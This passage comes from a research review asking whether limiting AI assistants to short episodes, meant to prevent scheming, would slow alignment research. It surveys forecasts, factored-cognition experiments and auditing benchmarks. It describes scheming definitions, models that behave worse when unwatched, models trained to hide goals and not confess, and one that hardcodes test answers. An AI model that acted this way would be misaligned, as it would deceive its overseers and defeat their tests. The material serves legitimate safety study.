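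| Pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | 3.12 | 7.50 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 2.12 | 1.38 |

Agent scaffolding is the software that turns a model into an agent, and post-training is the training that follows pre-training. Researchers in AI control try to make AI systems safe to use even if the systems are scheming. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily judge on their own.

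The average task-length scores are nearly equal, at about 5.5 for safety and 5.6 for capabilities. Within safety, the scores run from 2.12 to 7.62, so the field includes the areas with the shortest and longest tasks of all ten. Capabilities scores vary almost as widely, from 3.12 to 7.50. If these numbers are roughly right, knowing a project's area would help someone guess how much it would lose under the limit, but knowing only its field would help very little. Shah's objection to the task-length scores still stands, but it concerns much more advanced AIs.

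### Feedback and the gap between the fields

Wehner still concluded that most capabilities areas would speed up before safety areas. His overall averages were 6.45 for capabilities and 5.21 for safety. Feedback quality influenced him most. The average feedback score is about 3.4 for safety and 7.5 for capabilities, and the highest score in safety (AI control, 4.38) is below the lowest in capabilities (data generation, 6.00). With his weights, feedback accounts for about 1.2 points of the 1.24-point gap between the overall averages. The other factors roughly cancel out, mainly because safety research depends less on computing power.

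An area may need both short tasks and clear feedback to work well in short episodes, which would complicate the view that the difference lies within each field. Agent scaffolding, data generation, and training and inference efficiency all score 6 or more on both, and no safety area does. Interpretability and dangerous capability evaluations have short tasks but poor feedback. An assistant might finish a piece of interpretability work within one episode, but a person might still be unsure whether it was any good. However, weak feedback hinders work in these areas with or without a limit on episode length.

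The scheming scores matter too, because the limit is meant to prevent scheming. Wehner gave the safety areas 1 or 2 on this factor and the capabilities areas 7 to 9, because he thinks scheming AIs would mostly undermine safety work. He halved the factor's weight because he wasn't sure that AIs would scheme, and told Shah that removing it would not change his conclusion. Removing it would reduce the capabilities lead from 1.24 points to about 0.9. If a short-episode limit did prevent scheming, safety research would get most of the benefit on these scores, which could make up for some of the AI help it lost.

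### How much weight the forecast can bear

Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asked readers to take it lightly. He was quite uncertain about the individual scores and the weights, and his conclusions are sensitive to the weights. He also thought AI advances might speed up all the areas at nearly the same time, which would make their order matter less. His model leaves out partial automation, the points at which research has to wait for a person, the movement of researchers between areas, and how easily several workers can share a job. The last omission matters more for a time limit than for his own question, because an area where ten assistants can work side by side should lose less when each has to stop after two hours.

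He also described how someone could do the study properly. Researchers would walk an interviewer through one day from the past week, list the tasks they did, and discuss how long each one took and how they knew it had worked. He tried one such interview and learned, among other things, not to ask people for abstract ratings from 1 to 10. His own forecast consists of such ratings, and the AI systems that helped him are probably no better than people at giving them.

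Ben West, who works on data generation, suggested in a comment that another missing factor is whether an area benefits from many mediocre results or only from a brilliant one. AI control researchers can learn from many examples of an attacker hiding a back door in code, even if the tricks would fool only amateurs, but many mediocre ideas for improving pre-training would probably help nobody. Wehner agreed, and thought this favoured data generation, AI control and dangerous capability evaluations. Work of this kind probably also suits short episodes, since each example stands alone and a bad one does little harm.

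Another reader noticed that all five capabilities areas concern improvements to today's language models, so none would cover a discovery like the transformer, the design those models rely on. Wehner accepted that his forecast would matter much less if the most capable AI came from some other approach. The safety list includes its most conceptual area, alignment theory, but the capabilities list omits the work most like it. A fairer list might show even more variation within capabilities research and a lower average for task length.

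### Four kinds of alignment work

Scores for whole areas can hide internal differences as much as scores for whole fields do. Interpretability gets a single score of 7.62, but Wehner cites an analysis in which Hobbhahn counts insight-heavy interpretability among the safety work that is harder to automate. Africa (2026) sorts research by kind of work rather than by topic in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, a note he wrote in March 2026 to help his team plan. He began with five properties that he thinks determine how quickly AI will take over a task: how easily people can check the result, how well they have specified the task, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many subjects the work combines. Task length is not on his list. He found that the properties tend to go together and that they produce four categories.

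Specified execution is work where someone has already decided what to do, such as following a method from a paper or running a standard set of tests on a new model. Africa's interpretability example is training a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features) on a given layer with given settings. He expected AI to do nearly all such alignment work within 6 to 12 months.

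Open-ended technical work stays within one subject but leaves more to decide. Examples include finding out what one of those features represents and designing a new test for sycophancy, an AI's habit of telling people what they want to hear. Shah, whom Africa cites, thinks theoretical computer science will be slower to automate than experimental machine learning. In machine learning, a researcher can partly replace intuition by trying many things, but it is hard to check whether a theorist has left out the right details when simplifying a problem.

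Africa calls the next category formalization, which means turning a vague concern into a precise question. Someone might try to define deceptive alignment (roughly, scheming) precisely enough that a test for it would certainly test the right thing, or decide what a safety case about scheming would have to show and which evidence would be enough. An AI can suggest 20 possible definitions, but Africa thinks a person still has to judge which one captures the concern. He expected AI to make this work perhaps twice as fast, with no sudden improvement within 18 months.

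He expected strategic judgement to be automated last. It includes choosing a research agenda and weighing different kinds of evidence to decide how far to trust a model. He thought AI would help only at the margins, because such decisions draw on technical, philosophical and institutional knowledge at once.

Africa believes that formalization is the bottleneck for most of his team's research agendas. In three of the five, the team explicitly says it has not found the right precise questions. This is a small sample from one team, and he calls his quantitative evidence on formalization thin because he found no good benchmark for it. His evidence on specified execution is much better, with results from coding benchmarks and reports from AI companies about their own work. The claim about formalization seems plausible, but it rests mostly on the experience of people who do that work.

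### Where the limit would fall

Africa's categories suggest that the limit would do the most damage to the work in the middle of his list. Specified execution is easy to split into short episodes, because each new episode can work from the specification and a person can check the result. Formalization and strategic judgement are hard to split, but AI adds little to them so far, and much of what it adds comes from exchanges that last minutes. For example, an assistant can produce 20 candidate definitions well within a two-hour limit. The limit would hinder formalization more only if AI also became good at judging the definitions.

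Short episodes would restrict open-ended technical work more. Africa expected AI time horizons to reach four or five days by April 2027 on his middle projection, in which they double about every 129 days. He thought researchers could then hand over open-ended machine-learning experiments completely, though not a full cycle of research. His arithmetic works only if a day means 24 hours, so the projection comes to roughly 110 hours of skilled human work. An AI working at five times human speed would need about 22 hours, or eleven two-hour episodes with ten handovers.

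Whether those handovers would ruin the work depends partly on how researchers organise it. Africa had the impression that Anthropic prefers ten experiments on weak models to one expensive experiment on a big model, a style that would suit short episodes. He also says that Google DeepMind's research on debate between AI systems went slowly, despite a very strong team with access to automation, because many of the obstacles were hard to foresee. If an assistant runs into such an obstacle in its sixth episode, it can use only the notes from the first five to work out which earlier choice to reconsider.

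Africa classified only alignment research, but capabilities research seems to contain the same kinds of work. Wehner cites interviews by the research organisation Epoch AI in which machine-learning researchers agreed that AI would soon take over much of the implementation, and that coming up with hypotheses would take longer to automate. The limit would therefore probably shift both fields towards work that divides easily into short episodes. Safety researchers would run more standard tests and train more sparse autoencoders, and spend less of their time on new oversight methods. Capabilities researchers would put more effort into agent scaffolding and efficiency, and less into new ideas for pre-training.

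Researchers disagree about how bad this tilt towards checkable work would be for safety. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and he hopes that a huge amount of it will help them automate the conceptual part safely. On that plan, it is roughly right for the checkable work to come first. There is plenty of it to do. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's paper on the Anthropic experiment with AI agents, covered ten alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure. But if Africa is right, more execution will do little for the agendas that lack a precise question. A position paper, *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, goes further and disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable. If so, the safety work that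 matters most would gain little from AI assistants, whether their episodes were long or short.

Researchers may also be able to make more of their work divisible into short episodes. Wehner advises safety researchers to turn more of their problems into ones with a score, for example by deliberately building models with known flaws, and to write detailed research proposals that leave less for an AI to work out. Africa thinks new ways to check claims about alignment would help most, such as tools that quickly derive testable predictions from a definition. Each of these steps should make the work easier to split into episodes. But someone has to decide which flaws to build and what the score should measure. Those decisions are formalization, which Africa expects AI to help with only modestly.

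## Whether conceptual alignment work can be done in short pieces

Africa thinks most of his team's agendas still need vague concerns turned into precise questions. His example was defining deceptive alignment (roughly the same as scheming) well enough to write a test for it. Until the test exists there is no experiment to run, so people have to judge each candidate definition by argument. The job is also small enough to follow from start to finish through a series of two-hour episodes.

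### One definition in five episodes

In the first episode, the assistant lists candidate definitions. Suppose its notes end with three:

- Definition A: the AI performs well in training in order to gain power later. This is Carlsmith's definition of scheming.
- Definition B: the AI "covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective". Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, use this one in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* and credit it to Meinke and colleagues.
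- Definition C: the AI behaves worse when it believes nobody is checking. (No source proposes this one, but it is an easy one to think of.)

In the second episode, a fresh assistant reads the list and looks for counterexamples. B is unclear about a model that cheats on one coding task and hides it. Bowkis and colleagues note that their definition permits isolated misbehaviour such as reward hacking, so they don't seem to count such a model as scheming, but the wording could be read either way. C wrongly covers a model that is merely careless when nobody is looking, and it misses a schemer so cautious that it treats every situation as a possible test. A seems to leave out a model that has no interest in power and behaves well only to stop its developers from changing its values.

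In the third episode, the assistant checks each definition against all these cases. In the fourth, it recommends A with an extra clause about protecting the AI's values, and a researcher agrees.

The trouble comes in the fifth episode, when the assistant drafts the test. Definition A depends on a motive, which nobody can observe directly, so the assistant needs something it can measure. The obvious design, which puts the model in the same situation with and without signs that people are watching and counts any difference as deception, is definition C again. It will wrongly fail a careless model and pass a very cautious schemer. If the notes contain only "C: rejected", a fresh assistant may not notice the problem, because its task is to write a test, not choose a definition. If the notes explain why C was rejected, the assistant can add a condition that separates carelessness from strategy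 and tell the researcher that a pass is weak evidence.

The notes for all this would fill two or three pages, which an AI can read in seconds, so each handover takes almost no time. But anything left out of the notes is lost. An assistant may omit a reason that seemed too obvious, or fail to record how hard it searched. "No counterexample found" is much stronger evidence after two hours of looking than after five minutes. If the team later finds a clear way to tell isolated cheating from a hidden objective, it should reconsider B, but only someone who knows why the team dropped B will realise this.

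The researcher has no two-hour limit and may remember the reasons, so the risk grows as AI takes over more of the steps and no person follows all of them.

### Experiments on people with a few minutes each

The research organisation Ought ran the most direct experiments on dividing thought in this way, though with people instead of AIs. It studied factored cognition, the idea that a group can do complex thinking by splitting it into small, self-contained pieces, each done by someone who knows very little about the rest.

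A reader of one write-up vaguely remembered the aim of short pieces as having powerful AIs run only briefly, so that they couldn't develop in unfriendly directions. Another replied that the aim was less to prevent long-term goals than to start with something simple and already aligned, such as a person or an AI trained to imitate one, and make it more powerful by having many copies work together. Short pieces suited this partly because it is much easier to collect examples of what a person does in ten minutes than in ten years. On reflection, the second reader allowed that the first might have been closer to the truth than the reply suggested.

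Ought (2018) described Relay as a short exploratory project on the strategies people invent when the software doesn't force them to work through a tree of questions and answers. Goldhaber and Evans report the results in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a computer program. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and shared code, then passed both to someone who had not seen the earlier work. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers spent 48 hours, started 40 puzzles and solved four.

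That averages 72 minutes a puzzle, which might have been enough to solve many of them if one person had worked on each. But the players spread their time unevenly, and only 25 puzzles had more than five players. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code that none of them found in their ten minutes.

One player described opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten-minute turn reading it. This player made the most progress when someone had left a task that didn't require knowing the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players also began to mark which notes were worth reading, and some spent their turns tidying up for the people after them.

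Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay work by inexperienced players is probably less efficient than solo work on puzzles of this kind. They hadn't compared the two rigorously, and they thought players might improve with practice, but they decided not to continue. An AI would need almost no time for the reading that used up many of these turns, and two hours is a long time for an AI to look for one bad line of code. The puzzles were also easier than conceptual work in one respect, because Project Euler checks answers automatically, so the players knew when they had failed.

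A later experiment by Ought (2020) was closer to conceptual work. It tested whether people can judge an argument when each of them sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a short argument for the claim out of subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. The judges never saw the review. Each judge estimated how likely one step was to hold, and the claim counted as true only if the judges accepted every step.

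Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and collected 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When the arguments had two levels and Ought combined the judgments in the most favourable way, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones. But Ought chose that way of combining them after seeing the results, and with another reasonable choice the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

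In eight of those nine false claims, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. For example, one claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The steps in the argument showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the politics caused the excitement. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap, because the rules allowed only quotations and no quotation showed what was missing.

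Ought concluded that the method could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps. It hoped that larger arguments and better instructions would help. Someone who reviewed only the third episode of the definition project would face the same difficulty, because the comparison could look sound while missing an important counterexample.

### AI models that split long reasoning

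These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because people working for ten minutes are a poor stand-in for current AI. Researchers have recently tested similar ideas on AI models and got better results, but only on tasks with answers that a computer could check.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested a language model system on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves. Each call to a small language model handled one move and received only the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move. Several copies of the model voted on each move until one answer led by three votes. The system finished without an error.

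The mathematics explains why such small pieces helped. If one copy picks the right move with probability p, and the others always pick the same wrong move, then with a required lead of k votes:

chance of choosing the right move = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

A model that is right on 99% of moves will make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average. If copies of the model vote on each move and an answer needs a lead of four votes to win, the formula gives about a 99% chance of completing a million moves without a mistake. This works only if each copy is more likely to be right than wrong and the copies make their mistakes independently. The method also needs a strategy, which Meyerson and colleagues supplied to test execution separately from insight. In the definition project, finding the strategy is most of the work.

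The conditions can fail even on puzzles. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a line. Most moves were easy, but OpenAI's o4-mini got a few hard ones wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed the mistake. Each call saw only the current position, so later calls could not detect the error. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model plan eight moves ahead whenever the copies disagreed, and pooled the overlapping plans. This raised success from 16% to 56% at size 12, and from 0% to 76% at size 13, which takes 195 moves.

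Choosing a definition is probably more like a hard move in Checkers Jumping than an ordinary move in the Towers of Hanoi. Copies of one model may all favour the same flawed definition for the same reason. But looking ahead could help here too. A two-hour episode leaves plenty of time to sketch a test, and if the assistant in the fourth episode had done so before recommending a definition, it would probably have foreseen definition C coming back in time to deal with it.

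In *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a small model reasons for a while, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, deletes the reasoning and continues from the summary. Wu and colleagues trained it with a budget of 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When they gave it about 32 times as many, its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 40% to nearly 70%. They think the method works because models are often better at continuing from a summary than at solving the problem from scratch. The result is encouraging for a short-episode limit, because it shows that training on short stretches of work can help a model over much longer ones.

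Summaries can also leave out things that matter. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) reports a test in which a small model had to solve 64 multiplication problems in order. In one long run, the model got 47% right overall and under 5% of the last few, even though the problems were unrelated. When the run was cut every 2,048 tokens and the model continued from another model's summary, it got 73% right. Training the model that wrote the summaries raised this to 82%. Using a plain statement of which problems were finished, written by a fixed rule, raised it to 87.5%.

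About half of the untrained summaries stated which problems the model had finished, compared with 90% of the trained ones. One untrained summary read like a complete problem, so the model solved it and concluded that its task was over.

Cao and Xie's training method rewarded a summary when it led the model to continue much as it would have done with the full history. By itself, this reward strongly favoured copying the last few lines, because those matter most for what comes next. Cao and Xie had to adjust it so that the summaries would keep information needed later. Research notes could have the same problem. In the definition project, the reason for dropping C is not needed in the third and fourth episodes but is essential in the fifth, so an assistant that wrote its notes only for the next episode would probably leave it out.

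None of this research tested a short-episode limit. The pieces were far shorter than two hours, the models in the two summary experiments were small, and an assistant with no limit could use the same techniques whenever they helped. The experiments do suggest that a long unbroken run has less of an advantage than one might expect, because a model can lose track of its own earlier work even when nobody interrupts it.

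### Combining the pieces

Even if each episode goes well, somebody has to combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues warn that at this step people could draw an overconfident conclusion from sound results.

The argument starts from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. People do some of these tasks well, such as judging whether a photograph shows a bus. They make systematic errors on others, such as judging how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one. An AI trained on these flawed judgements will learn people's mistakes, and reviewers will tend to miss them.

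An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a research agent that puts a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name the model being tested might see.

An overall safety assessment is an estimate of how likely the next AI is to be scheming, and the pieces of evidence behind it may share a weakness. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same errors. Human reviewers share biases, and research papers share methods and assumptions.

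Their example is a set of ten papers that each give some evidence that the next AI is not scheming, but that may all rely on the same theory of how models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a team starts with even odds that the AI is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is still a one-in-ten chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence, the probability is about 5%, some fifty times higher, even though nobody made a mistake in any of the papers.

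Splitting the assessment into smaller questions doesn't remove the problem. Bowkis and colleagues think it helps if each question is easier to judge than the whole, but some of the small questions will still be fuzzy. Existing methods also assume that the answers are easy to recombine. In debate between AIs, for example, the argument should be a chain of deductive steps, so finding one bad step is enough to reject it. Ought's rule for film reviews worked similarly. Ten papers that each make safety somewhat more likely don't form a chain, and a reviewer could check each one and still miss what they share.

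That argument applies to automated alignment research with or without a limit on episode length, so the effect of a limit has to be inferred separately. Short episodes could make assistants worse at combining results, because qualifications tend to get left out of notes. A paper may conclude that a model is probably not scheming if a certain theory is right. The notes from that episode might keep the conclusion and omit the condition, and an assistant that later read ten such notes would take them for ten independent findings. The quality of the notes seems a bigger problem than time, since an AI can read ten papers in well under two hours if it is given them along with the notes.

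Short episodes could also make errors easier to catch. An assistant that has to stop must write down its reasoning, where a person can check it. The next assistant has no earlier answer to defend, and it could be a different model. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with largely different moves, so changing models between episodes might expose mistakes that one model would keep repeating. A limit would force developers to work this way, but they could also do it without one, by asking a long-running assistant for regular reports and giving them to another model to review.

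It is uncertain whether the checking would work. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving safety researchers faulty AI outputs without telling them, to see whether they would find the flaws. The post has no results, and the researcher who wrote it now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the amount of combining. An agent would regularly condense a large body of research into a few new results, and its score would depend on how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from those results alone. This is close to how Cao and Xie trained their summary-writer, and it would suit short episodes. The second agent could still inherit an unquestioned assumption, because it would score well by reproducing the original conclusions, even wrong ones.

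### Arguments that people already pass on in writing

Some features of conceptual work should make it easier to divide. Carlsmith points out that judging it doesn't have to wait for real-world experiments, which he gives as one reason it might prove easier to automate than empirical research. He also found the AI systems of early 2025 helpful for thinking through conceptual questions. But he worries more about evaluating conceptual alignment work than about evaluating any other kind.

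The lack of experiments in conceptual alignment work has mixed effects under a time limit. An assistant can search for counterexamples, find some and write them up in one episode, because it has no results to wait for. But interruptions do little harm when an assistant would be waiting for a test anyway, whereas one that is only thinking could have kept working. An assistant doing conceptual work would also have more handovers in a day of useful work, so each handover needs to lose less.

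Handovers may lose less in conceptual work because a half-finished argument is already text, so the next assistant receives the work itself along with the notes. Researchers have long passed arguments to one another through papers and comments, often without meeting. For example, Irving and colleagues proposed debate between AIs in 2018, with judges who would usually read the whole debate. Ought published its test of step-by-step judging in 2020. In 2026, Irving and three other researchers argued that debate still has no good way to combine uncertain evidence that shares a weakness. Over those eight years, the question became more precise as it passed between groups, mostly in writing.

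But those researchers did not start from nothing each time. Irving worked on the question at both ends of the eight years, and everyone involved could think about it for months between papers. A limit would stop AI assistants from doing that. Papers also omit a good deal. Bowkis and colleagues explain in a footnote how their definition of scheming differs from Carlsmith's, but not why they chose the broader one. A reader could ask them. The next assistant in a chain of short episodes would have only what the earlier ones had written up, unless the developer had saved the full record of their episodes and given it access.

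Keeping that record would recover many of the lost reasons, but it would require a longer memory across episodes than a strict limit is meant to allow. Bowkis and colleagues also propose an experiment that could show how much the record helps. Researchers would give agents the working documents, meeting notes and code from a finished project, and compare how well agents and people continue it. If the project were conceptual and some of the agents received only a summary, the difference in performance between the two groups of agents would be a fair estimate of how much is lost in the handover.

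## Whether interpretability and safety evaluation design can be done in short pieces

Interpretability researchers can check a guess by experiment, which was impossible in the definition project. If an assistant writes in its notes that a certain part of a model causes a behaviour, the next assistant can switch that part off and see whether the behaviour changes, so a wrong note should do less damage. Wehner also scored interpretability and dangerous capability evaluations as having the shortest tasks of his ten research areas. But this check is only one step in an investigation, and some other steps are harder to fit into two hours.

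### One interpretability study, step by step

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, writes rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They wanted to know how it arrived at "rabbit".

A language model writes one word at a time, so the researchers expected it to write most of the line without a plan and then choose a last word that made sense and rhymed with "grab it."

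To see inside the model, the researchers used a stand-in for it with 30 million features, units that often respond to one recognisable idea, such as a rhyming sound. They traced which features had contributed to "rabbit" and discarded the unimportant ones. They labelled the rest by reading examples of text that activated them, and sorted related features into groups by hand.

The results contradicted the researchers' guess. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. So the researchers hypothesized instead that the model picks candidate rhymes first and then writes towards one.

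The researchers tested this by interfering with the model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model changed the middle of the line so that it led up to "habit". When they added a "green" feature taken from another poem, the model could end the line with "green", but only if they added the feature at the line break. They then added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the matching word 70% of the time.

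Lindsey and colleagues did not study how to divide such work, so the link to episode length is an inference. The interventions would fit easily into short episodes, because an assistant would need to know only which features to change and what to expect. It would change a few features, run the model again and count the results. The work could also be split among twenty-five assistants, with one poem each.

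The team fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effect of any intervention, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. This practice would also suit a chain of short episodes, because one assistant could write down the prediction and another could test it.

Working out what to test is harder to split into short pieces. An assistant that labelled features one at a time might label a "rabbit" feature correctly but not notice that it was active in a surprising place, because noticing this requires knowing where the feature was expected to be active. Anthropic reported that understanding the circuits (the chains of features behind an answer) took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of a few dozen words. An AI can read the same material faster, so it might be able to study one poem in a single episode.

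But researchers learn how a model works by combining many such studies. When Lindsey and colleagues studied simple sums, they found a feature that was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same feature was active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, where the model was apparently working out the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. An assistant that first saw the feature in a citation could easily have labelled it "years ending in 5". To avoid this mistake, it would need the notes from the arithmetic study and a reason to look at them.

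The team also got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. A low success rate probably favours short episodes, since assistants could try many prompts at once and pass on the promising ones. But someone would still have to judge whether a failure came from the tools or from the model. For the other poems, the team could not tell whether the model had not planned or their tools had missed the features.

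### How AI agents have done at this work

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent work much like labelling and testing the features in the poem. They used six published circuit studies, in which experts had already explained what each component did. One of the circuits lets a small model finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

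The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, was told which components belonged to the circuit and had to explain them. It studied each component separately, using about 14 tool calls over four or five rounds. In each round it proposed three to five explanations, chose experiments and read the results. Claude then sorted the components into groups, using only the agent's written descriptions and a short summary of the evidence. A project limited to short episodes could work almost exactly this way, with a new episode for each component and a final one to group them from the notes.

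The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, but overall it did about as well as a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed batch of results and answered in one go.

To judge the groups without relying on expert opinion, Haklay and colleagues swapped parts of two components and measured how much the model's output changed, since components that do the same job should be interchangeable. By this measure, the agent's groups were on average less coherent than the experts' on all five circuits, though the difference was tiny on two. The gap was widest on the largest circuit, which had 64 components.

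Grouping was the only step that needed the evidence on every component together, and the system did it without running another experiment. The descriptions may have left out something that the grouping needed, or Claude might have grouped the components badly even if it had seen all the results. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the agreement with experts may come from memory, since Claude could recite the components of the Mary-and-John circuit without running any experiments. But it also used the experimental results, because its scores fell sharply when the researchers scrambled most of them. Still, agents will presumably do worse on circuits that nobody has published.

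It is harder to find out that something is wrong with a model in the first place. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 could talk to a model and, in some versions, use an extra tool. It had to make ten guesses at the model's hidden behaviour after writing 25,000 tokens, roughly 19,000 words. A run of this length would probably fit within a two-hour episode.

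At least one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another AI to write many varied texts for the model to continue.

Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that checking a hypothesis was easy and that thinking of the right one was hard. One of their models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. An interpretability tool showed the agents features about programming contests, but they kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In the poem study, the researchers similarly had to recognize that "rabbit" features at the line break meant the model was planning.

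*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether an investigator agent could find a single model's hidden goal. Single runs found it 13% of the time. The rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another AI process combine their findings. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic developed the agent on the same puzzle it used for the test. More time might not have helped the agents, which tended to fixate on their early ideas and had trouble keeping track of a long investigation in ways that a person would not.

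Agents with much larger budgets have had similar difficulties. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents tried to produce complete machine-learning papers. Experts found their initial hypotheses cogent and interesting, but when experiments proved these wrong, the agents struggled to find new approaches. They also made poor use of their instructions after their software compressed earlier parts of a run to make room, which is in effect a handover within the run.

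These results suggest that short episodes would hinder interpretability assistants less than one might expect, and that a fresh start may even help an agent that is stuck on a bad idea. But Anthropic's pooled agents worked in parallel, so their success doesn't show that twenty episodes in sequence could build on one another.

Passing notes between episodes can bring the fixation back. Sheshadri and colleagues gave some of their agents summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditing tool, had already held with the model. These agents questioned the model about a third as often as agents without summaries, and in half of their runs they used the questions to test ideas taken from Petri. They were better at finding a model that agrees with users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without summaries) but worse at finding one with strong hidden views on animal welfare (37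 of 64, compared with 60). Overall, their success rate was 30.9%, compared with 35.5% without summaries. An assistant that starts from the previous episode's notes may well have the same problem.

Notes can also be wrong in ways that only rerunning the work would reveal. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) assessed interpretability work by AI agents by running the code as well as reading the reports. The code often failed to run, for example because packages were missing, and 23.3% of the work lacked sufficient justification for its claims. An assistant that takes over a project should therefore probably rerun the most important result before trusting the notes. In interpretability this may take only a few minutes.

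It is not yet clear how much agents gain from looking inside models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that current tools for doing so have given interpretability agents no clear gains. Results on individual puzzles are more mixed. Anthropic found that interpretability tools were key to solving its hidden-goal puzzle. Sheshadri and colleagues tested agents on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, and a tool that shows active features raised success from 1 run in 16 to 8. Another tool that uses the model's internals reached 14, and two tools that only varied the prompts reached 15. If reading a model's internals adds little to what an agent can do now, limiting episode length takes little away, but this could change as the tools improve.

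### The four parts of evaluation design

Designing a safety evaluation involves at least deciding what to measure, building the test, running it, and judging what the score means. Some of these parts might fit into short episodes better than others. For example, one hidden behaviour in *AuditBench* is that the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. To test for this, somebody has to suspect that a model might favour certain users, write requests as if from people at different companies, run the model on them, and decide whether a small difference is favouritism or noise.

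Agents that could only talk to the model rarely discovered the behaviour. With a tool that made the model write the user's messages as well as its own, agents found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agents to check how it treated people from different companies. In this case a short experiment suggested what to test, and confirming it took only a little more conversation.

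A researcher usually has no such clue and has to argue about which failures matter, which is the kind of work Africa calls formalization. Bowkis and colleagues' *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* lists designing evaluations, writing code and running experiments as empirical work that AI agents could do. That seems right for building and running a test, but less so for deciding what the test should measure.

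Building a test for a behaviour that someone has already described is now largely automatic. Anthropic's evaluation agent designs, codes and runs the test, then analyses the results. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that did not. Most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, which are probably the ones researchers would most want help with.

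*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) automates tests of AI agents. For each type of scenario, it specifies the safety boundary, the pressure an attacker applies, the safe and risky ways the agent could respond, and the criteria for an AI judge. Students checked samples of the scenarios and labelled samples of the agents' behaviour without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. These checks were only for validation, and the system can run without them.

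Running and scoring a test should divide almost perfectly into short pieces, because each transcript can be handled separately. The problem is how far to trust the scores. *DailySafe* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge conversations about everyday situations and compared 300 of its judgements with a manual audit. The judgements matched the audit on safety in 89.7% of cases, on helpfulness in 88.0%, and on both in 87.0%. People had rechecked the disagreements, which may have raised these figures.

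This is good enough for comparing models that often misbehave, but much less useful when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations and the judge wrongly flags a tenth of the safe ones. The test will report a rate of about 11%, and about nine in ten of the flagged cases will be false alarms. A person or an assistant who sees only "11%" in the notes will draw the wrong conclusion, even with many hours to work.

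### When a good test already exists

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the closest thing to a trial of safety research in short episodes. In this Anthropic experiment, AI agents reduced deception in a language model. The experiment also appears under a less cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

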